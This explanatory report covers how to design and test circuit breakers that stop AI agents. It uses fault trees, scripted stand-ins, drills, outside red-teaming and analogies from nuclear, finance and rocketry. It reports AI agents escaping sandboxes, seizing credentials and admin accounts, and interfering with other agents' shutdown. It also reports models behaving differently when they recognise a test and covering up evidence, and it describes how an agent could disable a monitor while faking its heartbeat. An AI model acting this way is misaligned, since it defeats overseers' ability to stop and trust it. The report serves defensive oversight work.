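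According to prosecutors quoted by Security Affairs, the plan was to keep the safety systems from working while the refinery appeared to run normally. Instead, the malicious software caused a fault, and the safety systems shut the refinery down twice because they were designed to fail safe. If the software had worked as planned, the safety systems would have looked healthy to operators but been unable to act.

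An AI breaker faces the same danger if an agent can disable the monitor while keeping its heartbeat going. The test messages suggested earlier as a heartbeat would reveal this, as long as each one is different so the agent can't replay an old answer.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners of these controllers to remove and lock away the key that allows reprogramming, and to display an alarm whenever the switch is in its programming position. It also warned against connecting a laptop that has been on another network to the safety network before cleaning the laptop. An AI developer can similarly keep the breaker's rules read-only in normal operation, and alert people outside the team whenever someone unlocks them.

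### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its agents, without a human attacker, obtained access tokens for the cloud services that manage identities and store secrets. Anyone who controls the identity service may be able to lock responders out. Many workloads also shared a single credential for the software-package service that the agents used to escape, so one weakness gave agents in many separate runs the same opportunity.

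OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. It advises assuming that models will find unknown flaws and try to attack the control environment.

By late August, it had put high-risk code behind two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. It had also added technical controls to prevent a workload from changing its own network limits. It was still installing more sensors on the machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

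About a month later, an agent in a training run still reached a public chatbot. Either the new layers didn't cover that run, or both missed the same route. In the second case, their failures were not independent, even if they ran on separate equipment.

These measures mostly strengthen containment and detection. OpenAI does not say which accounts and machines its planned company-wide shutdown tool will use. If responders have to log in through an identity service that agents can take over, the tool would have the same weakness that was exposed in July.

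### Who can trip it, and who can turn it off

Every check on a stop command also slows legitimate stops, so the breaker should be easy to trip and hard to disable. Any engineer on duty should be able to pause a run alone. Disabling the breaker, loosening its limits or restarting after a serious trip should require two people from different teams, so that nobody can do these things alone, with one stolen account or by deceiving one employee.

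A broad stop, such as cutting off every customer, is an exception that could take two people. One could throttle the service immediately and the other could confirm the full shutdown. The company should authorise enough people for this to work at night. Suppose each answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, independently of the others. With only two people, there is a 64% chance that both answer within ten minutes. With five, the chance that at least two do is over 99%.

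The keys for stopping the system should also be separate from those for running it. The breaker's account should be able to block connections and revoke credentials, but not to open connections or issue credentials. An intruder who steals this account can then cause an outage, but can't use it to free an agent. Restarting should require a different key, held by different people.

Malicious trips remain a problem. A competitor or blackmailer may want the outage, or an attacker may trip the breaker repeatedly until tired staff turn it off. Signed commands help if each one also carries a time and a serial number, so nobody can record an old command and resend it. But signatures can't fully protect a fail-safe breaker, because anyone who cuts the heartbeat's cable will trip it. The company can limit the damage by having each heartbeat control only a small area.

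The rule suggested earlier, to stop every copy of a model after any sign of interference with the breaker, has a similar weakness, because an attacker could trigger the full stop just by faking interference. The company can accept that risk for internal tests. For a service with many customers, it could stop the affected agents at once, block new starts everywhere, and give two people ten minutes to prevent the full stop.

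After any trip, staff need records that the agents could not have changed. The breaker should send its log to a machine under a separate account, where the sending programs can add entries but can't edit or delete them. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who checks can see a later change. The log should also record each stop command and the network's confirmation, in case an agent falsifies its own transcript.

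### When a second breaker isn't worth it

Adding a second breaker can also backfire. If either breaker can stop the agents, the company gets false trips from both. The second breaker needs updates, passwords and trained staff, and it gives attackers another powerful account to steal.

After the Salem failure, W. Kerr raised an objection of this kind at an NRC meeting. A task force had proposed adding a second, diverse shutdown system to Westinghouse reactors. According to the minutes, Kerr asked how this fix matched the problem if poor maintenance and poor management had caused the failure. Managers who neglect one breaker may well neglect a second. The final rule did not require the second system for Westinghouse reactors, though Kerr's question may not have been the reason. According to another NRC document on the same kind of failure, engineers had considered a second shutdown system but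 had not proposed a completely acceptable design.

The beta-factor calculation partly supports Kerr. A single breaker tested monthly misses about 0.4% of demands. Two breakers tested yearly, with 10% of failures shared, miss 0.77%, nearly twice as many. A company that rarely tests its breaker should test it more often before buying a second one.

But frequent testing won't help if an agent takes over the only breaker between tests, or if the monitor can't recognise a certain attack. A second breaker can help in both cases if it is different enough from the first. With monthly tests of both and the same 10% of shared failures, the pair would miss about 0.0004 of demands, a tenth as many as the single breaker.

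Some parts of the breaker cost more to duplicate than others. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, so a second monitor of the same kind would raise the total to about 40%. A separate emergency account, a second route to the firewall and an agreement with the model's host cost far less. A reasonable compromise is one expensive classifier, a few simple hard limits that trip the breaker without it, and two fully separate ways of stopping the agents. The simple limits will miss subtle sabotage, but they need little computing power and can keep working after an agent has disabled the classifier.

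## Testing the breaker against worst cases

To test a circuit breaker, a developer works backwards from each dangerous event in the specification and lists the faults that could keep the breaker from stopping it. Testers then recreate those faults and measure how long a simulated agent keeps acting. They start by testing parts separately and finish with tests in live operation.

### Working backwards from a failure

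Engineers derive scenarios with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the failure they want to avoid and branches into its possible causes. They join causes with "or" when any one of them is enough and with "and" when all of them must occur.

Take the company with 300 coding agents in two cloud regions. Suppose an agent has started a script that uploads passwords to an unknown machine. The failure is that uploads continue more than 12 minutes after the breaker decides to stop the agents. Any of these could cause it:

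- No command goes out, because the automatic rule fails and nobody sends the command by hand.
- The commands go out, but the firewall doesn't apply the block and the servers don't shut down.
- The block works, but recovery software restarts the work somewhere the block doesn't cover.

The model developer's gateway isn't in this tree, because cutting off the model doesn't affect a script that is already running.

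The testers then ask why each of these would happen. Suppose the firewall block can fail because the cloud's control plane is unreachable (C), the breaker can't log in (L), or the firewall rule contains a mistake (R). The server shutdown can fail because of C, because of L, or because the servers hang (H). Both stops fail when:

**(C or L or R) and (C or L or H) = C or L or (R and H)**

Although the company has two stops, C alone can defeat both, and so can L alone. Engineers call a set of faults a *minimal cut set* if together they cause the failure but would not if any one of them were removed. Here the sets are C, L, and the pair R and H. Single faults go to the top of the test list. An emergency account that bypasses the login service removes L as a single fault, leaving C as the only one.

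A fault tree contains only the causes its designers thought of, so they should check it against real incidents, of which there are many. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* relays a September 2026 Axios report that counts both successful and failed attempts by models to get past their limits. The designers should add a branch for any incident that doesn't fit an existing one.

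### Seven conditions to combine

Most worst cases for an AI breaker combine a dangerous event with one or more of these conditions.

| Condition | How testers create it | Why it belongs on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | Run at least twice the highest traffic of the past six months | Knight Capital's monitoring display lagged under load |
| Lost network link | Block the breaker's normal route to one region | Facebook lost its main and back-up routes together |
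| Login service down | Refuse every login by staff and by the breaker | Many emergency tools share one login |
| No staff response | Have the first two people on duty ignore the alert | Nobody acted on Knight's 97 warning emails |
| Work that restarts itself | Leave Kubernetes and the job queue set as in live use | Both replace or repeat stopped work by default |
| Second region or supplier out of reach | Make its control plane refuse commands | Google's regions recovered at different speeds |
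| Compromised operator account | Let a tester use one against the breaker | OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts |

Testing at twice the peak load comes from financial regulation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to run one test with twice the highest number of messages they sent and received in the previous six months, and another with twice their highest trading volume. The tests must not affect live trading.

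The firm does this as part of a yearly self-assessment. Under Article 10 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, it must also test that the controls in Articles 12 to 18 can withstand the stress. Article 12 covers the "kill functionality", which lets a firm withdraw some or all of its orders in an emergency. The British version of the regulation, from the country's financial regulator, the FCA, also requires firms to set out their test methods before they deploy or substantially update a trading system. An AI developer could adopt all of this with little change.

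For AI agents, though, twice the peak is only a minimum, because a runaway system can far exceed normal traffic, as Knight's did. Testers should raise the load in a copy of the system until the monitor or the stop command fails, then cap the number of agents and requests well below that point.

### Choosing among 128 combinations

Seven conditions that are each present or absent give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. At half a day per test, one dangerous event would take 64 working days and four events would take about a year, by which time the system would have changed. A sensible selection, in order, is:

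1. Normal conditions, then each of the seven conditions alone.
2. Every cut set of one or two faults from the tree.
3. Conditions that share a cause. If the alerting service uses the company's login, an outage there means that nobody responds either.
4. Conditions that an agent could create for itself. An agent with an operator's account may be able to overload the monitor or block its network link.
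5. A few crowded tests, to catch combinations that nobody thought of.

Five crowded tests are enough to include every pair of conditions:

| Test | Conditions present at the same time |
|---|---|
| A | Peak load, lost link, login down, no staff response |
| B | Peak load, lost link, restarts, second region out of reach |
| C | Login down, no staff response, restarts, compromised account |
| D | Peak load, login down, second region out of reach, compromised account |
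| E | Lost link, no staff response, restarts, second region out of reach, compromised account |

All 21 pairs appear in at least one test, along with 24 of the 35 possible groups of three. Combining conditions reduces the number of tests, but testers can't tell from a failed test which condition was responsible, so they have to remove conditions one by one until the breaker works. One fault can also hide another. If the lost link in test A stops every command, testers learn nothing about how the breaker performs under peak load. Tests that combine many conditions should therefore supplement the simpler ones, not replace them.

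### A test load that doesn't cooperate

Testing a breaker on a real agent may make the breaker look better than it is. The agent might refuse the dangerous task, finish early or comply with a request to stop. Its activity would then stop even if the firewall block had never worked.

Testers can use a *scripted stand-in*, a simple program that runs in place of an agent, with the same network access and the same kinds of credentials. Every second, it sends a harmless, numbered message to the testers' own recording machine along each route an agent could use. It also starts copies of itself, adds jobs to the queue and retries whatever fails. It ignores all requests to stop, so its messages stop only when something cuts it off.

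Real models would be unreliable for testing a breaker because they often don't try to interfere with a shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 study in which Amelie Knecht and three colleagues tested whether 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. The models interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, so more than 60% of those runs would not have tested a breaker against interference. In control experiments, the rate was 8.4%. At that rate, 20 independent trials would produce fewer than two attempts at interference on average, and about one time in six they would produce none.

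The rate can also change with a model's setup. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A breaker test in that setup might therefore never produce a demand on the breaker.

A stand-in also behaves identically before and after a repair to the breaker, so testers can compare the results. Its numbered messages show to the second when the last action happened, and it can't improvise a real attack if the breaker fails. But for the same reason, it won't look for a way around the block or produce the reasoning that a classifier reads. To test the classifier, developers can replay recorded transcripts of real agents, and people can look for ways around the block.

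Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a similar exercise called a stand-down drill. After telling an agent to stop, the organisation checks that it has no remaining access and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends testing agents as a team, because testing them individually can miss what they accomplish together. Stand-ins should therefore work in teams too, passing jobs and credentials to one another. The article also says organisations should make sure that agents "will obey an order to stop", which is a weaker test because it relies on the agent's cooperation.

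### From single parts to the full path

Testers first test each part alone. They send the monitor recorded examples of dangerous behaviour, apply the firewall block a hundred times, and time how long a disabled key keeps working. These tests are easy and safe to repeat.

Nuclear plants have long tested shutdown equipment in this way. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires reactor protection systems to allow periodic testing while the reactor is running, including independent tests of each channel. Plants like Salem typically test one of the two trip breakers at a time, alternating between them every month or two. A bypass breaker carries the current while the breaker under test opens, so the reactor keeps running.

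After the Salem failures, the NRC also called for separate tests of the two devices that can open each breaker. If both are triggered at once, the breaker opens even when one is stuck, so the test misses the fault. An AI developer should therefore disable the gateway stop while testing the network block, and vice versa.

Testing each part separately misses faults in the connections between them. For example, the monitor may correctly raise an alarm but send it to an address that has been out of use since the last update. Reactor engineers overlap the sections they test so that the tests also cover the connections. A developer can go further and test the full path in a copy of the system, where a stand-in for the AI starts to misbehave and nobody intervenes until its messages stop.

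The copy is rarely exact. It may have fewer servers, looser permissions or simulated suppliers. Testers should write down every difference, because the live tests have to cover whatever the copy can't.

### Drills and live stops

The next test is a drill with the people who would be on duty. OpenAI runs preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through" possible scenarios, according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. A discussion is an easy way to check whether everyone knows who may order a stop, but it can't measure how long a tired engineer takes to find the right command at night.

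In a practical drill, the testers send a real alert to whoever is on duty, who then has to use only the written instructions to stop stand-ins in the copy. At least one drill should repeat the failure of September 20, when OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work. The testers disable the automatic stop without telling the staff, and time how long someone takes to notice and stop the run by hand.

The next test is an unannounced partial stop in live operation. Cloud companies use a similar method called *fault injection*, deliberately breaking parts of a service to see whether the rest keeps working. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* describes this type of testing as simulating incidents such as network outages and server crashes. The tools it lists include Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are available to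 respond.

Facebook ran larger drills that disconnected whole data centres and regions. After its outage in October 2021, the company said that the drills had helped it restore services safely, but that it had never simulated losing its backbone, which was the fault that occurred. Even an ambitious testing programme tests only the scenarios on its list, which is why the fault tree comes before the tests.

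For an AI breaker, a live test could place one stand-in among 15 of the company's 300 agents and let the breaker stop that group. These rules keep it reasonably safe:

- A controller outside the on-duty team knows about the test and can end it at any moment.
- The group is small enough that losing it for a day would do little harm.
- The other breaker stays switched on.
- The controller cancels the test if a real alarm arrives.
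- Staff know that such tests happen, but treat every alarm as real until the controller tells them otherwise.

### An attempt by outsiders

Finally, people who didn't build the breaker try to defeat it. They should try to keep a stand-in working after a stop, and to disable the breaker or loosen its limits. The exercise is worth running twice, once with only an agent's normal access and once with the design documents and one operator's account. The second version is a better guide to what an intruder or a capable agent might achieve after weeks inside the company.

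Some financial firms in the EU must already undergo tests of this kind, which imitate real attackers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets requirements for the scope and method of each phase, the use of a firm's own staff as testers, and results, closure and remediation. An AI developer should likewise treat the test as unfinished until the outside testers have retested the repaired breaker.

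### What to measure

The most important figure is the *time to the last action*, which testers should take from the recording machine's log because a dashboard may show only when the breaker sent its command. Similarly, reactor engineers at plants like Salem count response time from the moment a measurement crosses its limit until the devices that hold the control rods lose voltage.

The pass mark should apply to the slowest stand-in. If 299 of 300 stop within 40 seconds and the last one continues for 14 minutes, the average is under 43 seconds, but the breaker has missed its 12-minute limit.

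Testers should then count everything still active, including programs, queued jobs, open sessions and working credentials. They should count again after 24 hours, since a scheduled job may not start until the next morning. They shouldn't rely only on the breaker's own list, which will omit anything the breaker overlooked during the stop. The cloud provider's usage records are a good independent check because the provider still bills for forgotten servers.

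*Actions completed elsewhere* are those that outside systems accepted after the trip. A stand-in can submit numbered test payments or code changes, and testers can look up each number in the outside system. Some will have been sent before the trip, so the count is rarely zero. The specification should state how many are acceptable and how staff reverse them.

Stand-ins also make it easy to test whether the evidence survived. If a stand-in sent 10,000 numbered messages before the stop and the logs contain only 9,400, an investigator would miss 6% of its messages. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

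*Time to recover* needs two figures, one for starting the fallback and one for returning to normal, because they can differ widely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. A recovery test should therefore include the approval process and check that nothing restarts without approval.

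### A sample plan

Here is a possible plan for the coding-agent company, with invented results. All times run from the breaker's decision unless otherwise noted in the table, and every test in the copy has a 12-minute limit.

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each part alone, 100 times | Every firewall block within 1 minute, every key disabled within 4 | Pass: slowest took 40 seconds and 3 minutes 10 seconds |
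| 2. Copy: 600 stand-ins at twice peak traffic | Last outside message within 12 minutes, nothing running after 24 hours | Pass: 1 minute 50 seconds |
| 3. Copy: login service down | Within 12 minutes, using the emergency account | Pass: 4 minutes |
| 4. Copy: lost link, work restarts itself | Within 12 minutes, and no replacement agent reaches the internet | Pass: 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| 5. Copy: one region's control plane down, upload script running | Last upload within 12 minutes | **Fail:** uploads continued until testers ended the script after 31 minutes |
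| 6. Copy: tester has an operator's account | Tester can't release an agent or loosen a limit | Pass |
| 5, repeated after the repair | Last upload within 12 minutes | Pass: 65 seconds |
| 7. Night drill with the automatic stop disabled | Manual stop ordered within 8 minutes of the failed command | Pass: 6 minutes |
| 8. Unannounced stop of 15 live agents | Within 12 minutes, complete logs, normal work back within 2 hours | Pass: 55 seconds; normal work back in 80 minutes |
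| 9. Three weeks of attempts by outsiders | All serious findings repaired and retested | Pass: two findings, both repaired and retested |
| Release decision | No missed time limit outstanding | Release approved |

The 8-minute limit in test 7 is the reserve in the earlier 26-minute budget.

Test 5 recreated the single fault C from the fault tree. The firewall block and the server shutdown both needed the control plane, so neither worked in that region. The gateway cut the agents off from the model within five minutes, as designed, but the uploads continued afterward.

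The company postponed the drill and the live test, because a known fault in the stopping path makes a live test riskier and its result less useful. It then added a relay in each region, a small server that all the agents' outside traffic must pass through. The relay forwards traffic only while it receives a signed heartbeat from the breaker. To stop the agents, the breaker stops sending the heartbeat, and the relay closes a minute later, without help from the control plane. Uploads in a region can now continue only if the control plane is unreachable and that region's relay fails to close.

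The repair also created a new cause of false trips, because a crash of the breaker's server would now disconnect the agents. The company ran the relays on normal work for two weeks, counted one such trip and accepted it. It then repeated tests 1 to 6, because the relays had changed the path that all six tests use. A relay that passed test 5 might still have failed at twice peak traffic.

Whoever approves the release should set the pass marks and the consequences of a failure before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to decide that 14 minutes was close enough to the limit. In this plan, a missed time limit blocks the release. With incomplete logs or slow recovery, a limited release could still go ahead, for example of agents without internet access, if a named executive accepts the gap in writing and sets a date for closing it.

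### What AI developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published an end-to-end stopping time from a test. The closest figures come from real incidents, such as OpenAI's slow manual stop on September 20.

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, which promotes safe AI development, looked for containment plans in the public documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It defined a containment plan as a protocol that sets out which access the company revokes, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely. Inc. Russia reports that most of the five companies had neither published nor demonstrated one. OpenAI scored best overall, and Anthropic and Meta scored worst.

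A review of public documents can't show whether a company without a published plan has a private one. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the review didn't reflect all of the company's safety measures, but didn't say whether it had an unpublished plan. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, said that companies have legal reasons to be vague, because breaking a specific public promise could lead to a lawsuit over deceptive advertising. This is a fair explanation for missing promises, but a weaker excuse for not publishing the result of a test that a company has already run.

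OpenAI told the same reporters that it has a procedure for restricting access, suspending workloads and shutting a model down completely, and that it has used the procedure in practice.

Developers have published more about tests of containment and monitoring. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments, and automated probes that check whether controls work as intended. It recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their most important security guarantees. TechSpot reports that the requirements for research workloads OpenAI had suspended include automated attack simulations. OpenAI could extend its automated probes to the breaker itself by tripping it on a harmless stand-in every day.

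Outsiders have examined the monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, with substantial access to the systems and the staff who ran them, and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026). Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on sabotage risk. The exercise also produced recordings of agents carrying out covert attacks, which Anthropic can use to improve its monitoring.

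In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had run a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot test of the Anthropic feature that decides whether to allow or block a coding agent's next action.

These exercises focused on how well a company detects or blocks dangerous actions, not on how long a full shutdown takes. Axios reports that Anthropic likewise focuses more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. But on September 20, OpenAI's monitor worked and its automatic stop didn't.

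California may eventually ask for more, since Governor Newsom's executive order calls for ongoing independent checks of shutdown mechanisms, according to Financial Express. Developers don't have to wait for a rule to publish, for each scenario, the number of stand-ins, the slowest stopping time and what was still running a day later. This information would not show an attacker how to get past the breaker.

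## What passing the tests does and does not show

The coding-agent company's breaker had passed every test by the end of the release plan. After the repair, all five of the automatic breaker's full-path stops worked, four in the copy and one on live agents. This is good evidence that the parts are properly connected, but very weak evidence of how often the breaker will fail.

### How many successes it takes

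If a breaker fails with probability *p* each time it trips, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual test is to find the failure rate at which such a run of luck would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If a breaker passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. This approximation works well once *n* is above about 30. For five passes, the exact bound is 45%. A breaker that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five of the company's tests about one time in twenty.

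| Claim, at 95% confidence | Successes needed in a row | At one test a month | At one test a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at most 1 time in 10 | 29 | 2.4 years | 1 month |
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 years | 10 months |
| At most 1 in 200 (the earlier target of 0.005) | 598 | 50 years | 20 months |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 years | 8 years |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 0.005 target from 598 to about 950. Strictly speaking, if the company repairs the fault, the count restarts from zero because the repaired breaker is a different breaker.

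Software can trip a breaker on a harmless stand-in hundreds of times a day, so a company could collect 598 successes in a week. These tests would reveal faults that occur at random, such as a command that sometimes times out, but few of the faults that develop over months, such as an expired certificate or a removed permission. Daily tests over 20 months cover both kinds.

### From 2,995 tests to three

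The same arithmetic applies to rocket safety equipment that destroys itself when it works. A *flight termination system* blows up an off-course rocket, or shuts off its engines, before the rocket can reach people. For the most reliable class of these systems, the US rules in the eCFR require the part on board the rocket and any part on the ground to each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. If both parts only just meet this figure, the whole system works about 99.8% of the time.

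The FAA (2019), which licenses American commercial launches, says a direct demonstration would take 2,995 tests without a failure and calls this impracticable. Engineers instead generally test three units under conditions harsher than any they expect in flight. They also check the batch of parts that will fly and test the system again once it is installed.

The analysis behind the 0.999 figure matters as much as the tests. In an older version of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), the figure is a "predicted reliability". Engineers had to look for single faults that could disable the system, then calculate its reliability with a statistically valid model. The figure is therefore inferred from design, tests and calculation rather than from a count of actual failures.

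Replacing 2,995 tests with three requires strong assumptions. Engineers must know which stresses make the equipment fail. More stress must make failure more likely, so that a unit that survives severe shaking has a safety margin at normal levels. And the units that fly must be built like the ones engineers tested.

These assumptions hold fairly well for some parts of an AI breaker. If a firewall block works with 3,000 stand-ins, it will probably work with 300 agents. Testers can also add a margin to attack tests by giving outsiders more time and access than any agent should have. But a more capable agent may find a different weak point instead of just pushing harder on the same one, and passing a test against a weaker agent then provides no margin.

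Testing a breaker's parts separately and adding up the results also takes more trials than testing the whole breaker. If a breaker has three parts and testers try each one 598 times without a failure, the upper bounds of 0.005 on each part's failure probability add up to 0.015. To support a bound of 0.005 for the whole breaker this way, they would need about 1,800 successes for each part, and they still wouldn't have tested the connections between the parts.

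FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft on less demanding termination systems for rockets, assigns a system a reliability of zero if it can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act. An AI circuit breaker should likewise get no credit for any event in which the agents could control the machine the breaker runs on, no matter how many drills it has passed.

### Starship, April 2023

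SpaceX first launched a complete Starship rocket on April 20, 2023. The rocket went off course, and its automatic safety system issued a destruct command. In a letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) wrote that Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay". Foust reports in *Starship after the dust settles* that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds.

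SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected. The journalist O'Callaghan reports in *Aerospace America* that, according to Musk, the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord, and thicker air lower down had probably helped to break it apart. The system detected the problem and correctly set off its charges, but the rocket at first stayed in one piece, so tests of the sensors, the computer and the detonators could all have passed even though the system did not destroy the rocket immediately.

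The last step on this flight took 40 seconds, much longer than the few seconds saved by automating the decision. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but a similar delay just after launch could have endangered spectators.

The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. The equivalent fault in an AI breaker is a firewall that confirms a block while an existing connection keeps uploading, and a test would miss this fault if it ended at the confirmation.

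### Scenarios nobody imagined

Even a test that measures the final effect covers only the conditions the testers chose, as Facebook's drills did before its 2021 outage.

Testers can roughly estimate how much they are missing with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of incidents so far. For example, if six of a company's 40 recorded incidents were the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 15%. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, so it is probably too low after the model changes.

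It is best to build a breaker that relies less on testers imagining each kind of failure. The relays in the sample plan stop outside traffic regardless of why the agents misbehaved, so testers have to find every exit from the agents' network. That list is much shorter than a list of every way an agent could go wrong, and testers can check it with a scan. The relays would still fail if there were an exit nobody knew about, like the one an OpenAI agent found on September 20.

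### A system that may respond to the breaker

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the breaker is as likely to fail on a real demand as in a test, which isn't true if agents interfere with it. Suppose the breaker fails on 0.5% of ordinary demands, and agents disable it before it can act in 5% of real emergencies. It would then fail in about 5.5% of emergencies, eleven times the target, and routine drills would never reveal the higher rate.

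An AI system will not necessarily resist being stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this depends on the system and the constraints around it. In experiments, some models have interfered with another agent's shutdown, at rates that varied greatly with the set-up. Nobody can turn those rates into a probability that a particular company's agents will do the same.

An agent can act only through the accounts, tools and network routes it can reach. If none of them leads to the breaker, the agent's inclination to interfere matters much less, and the developer does not have to guess at it. Auditors and outside attackers can check directly whether such a route exists. Evidence that none exists weakens as models get better at finding unknown flaws, so a test in which last year's model found no route should carry little weight this year.

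### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its surroundings suggests it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being scored and acted on that. Perez cites the outside investigators' finding that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked. OpenAI's models also behaved very differently in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Both findings show how much behaviour can depend on the setting, but neither measures how often models recognise a test.

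Suppose a model interferes with its monitor in 5% of real runs, recognises 90% of tests, and never interferes in a test it recognises. Testers would then see interference in only 0.5% of test runs, and would have a 74% chance of seeing none in 60 runs. Tests can also provoke behaviour that would be rarer in use. The July agents, for example, had a scorer to fool, which a customer's ordinary task does not have.

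If a model can recognise a test, the figures most in doubt are those that depend on its own conduct, namely how often it will create a demand on the circuit breaker and how often the monitor will notice. Results from testing a firewall, or from using a scripted stand-in for the model, are much less affected, because a firewall works the same way in a test as in an emergency and a script cannot recognise a test.

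Developers can borrow a method from rocketry called *shadow mode*. The FAA wanted evidence that automatic termination systems made the right decisions before it accepted them, and launch companies had flown them without the power to destroy anything. An AI breaker can monitor real work for several weeks and record when it would have tripped. The model has no artificial task to recognise, and reviewers can compare the breaker's decisions with what the agents actually did. Shadow mode produces a good count of false trips. It provides less evidence about missed dangers, because real work may contain very few, and it doesn't test whether the breaker can actually stop the agents.

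### When the evidence expires

Launch rules cover changes that make old evidence unreliable. Under the eCFR, a company that alters a safety-critical system or procedure must apply to change its licence, because its earlier application no longer describes what it will fly.

AI developers have begun to set similar dates for reviewing their model reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if connecting the model to other software increases the risk. A new tool can therefore make a report out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

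It makes more sense to decide beforehand which results each kind of change affects than to throw out all the evidence after every change. Throwing it all out would be wasteful, and staff would soon start finding reasons why a change didn't count.

| Change | Results that expire | Results that mostly survive |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Detection rates, attempts by outsiders, shadow-mode results | Time to block the network or disable a key |
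| A new tool or credential for the agents | The fault tree, the list of exits, full-path tests | Detection rates for behaviour that doesn't involve the tool |
| A new network, cloud or login arrangement | Stopping times, full-path tests, attempts by outsiders | The monitor's results on recorded transcripts |
| A new monitor or threshold | Detection rates, false trips, full-path tests | Time from the stop command to the last action |
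| New staff on duty | Night drills | Automatic tests |

Frequent changes also limit what a count of successful tests can show. A company that tests once a day and changes something important every two months gets at most about 60 relevant successes before each change, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. With ten tests a day, it could support a claim that the rate is below 0.5%, but only for faults that would appear within those two months.

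### Tests that can do harm

A full stop in live operation gives the most realistic evidence, but it can cut off people who depend on the service, and the restart may go wrong. Launch companies can agree with the FAA in advance that a test may damage their own equipment. Under the eCFR, they provide the test's objectives, limits, expected outcome and risks. The arrangement doesn't cover serious injuries, damage to other people's property or dangerous debris outside the hazard area.

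An AI developer could write a similar page before each live test, setting an absolute limit on harm to outsiders. It could then stop its agents in small groups, so that 20 tests of 15 agents each would cover all 300. These tests wouldn't show what happens when all 300 stop and restart together, which is when overloads like the one in Google's larger regions appear.

A complete stop on the real servers is easiest to test before release, when no customer depends on the system and the developer loses only a few hours of its own work. After a year of use, the same test might disrupt thousands of businesses, and the company will have good reasons to keep postponing it. This is a strong practical argument for making one full live stop a condition of deployment.

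### What a written safety case adds

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A list of passed tests leaves the reader to work out what the results prove, whereas a safety case has to state each claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions linking the two.

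Developers have to make the safety case for frontier training before the run starts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's published rules don't cover all such work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

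OpenAI's safety case for the run of September 20 covered containment and detection, but not the stop itself. For the coding-agent company, a case for *stopping* might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor notices an agent sending out passwords within 5 minutes | Replayed transcripts, shadow mode | A kind of upload that it has never flagged |
| The breaker orders a stop within 1 more minute | Full-path tests | An alert sent to a disused address |
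| The last outside message comes within 12 minutes of the order | Stand-ins in the copy and live operation | An exit that bypasses the relays |
| No agent can disable the breaker | Access review, three weeks of attempts by outsiders | A more capable model, or a new credential |
| If all this fails, the damage stays within a stated limit | Limits on what each agent's credentials can open | A credential that opens more than its record shows |

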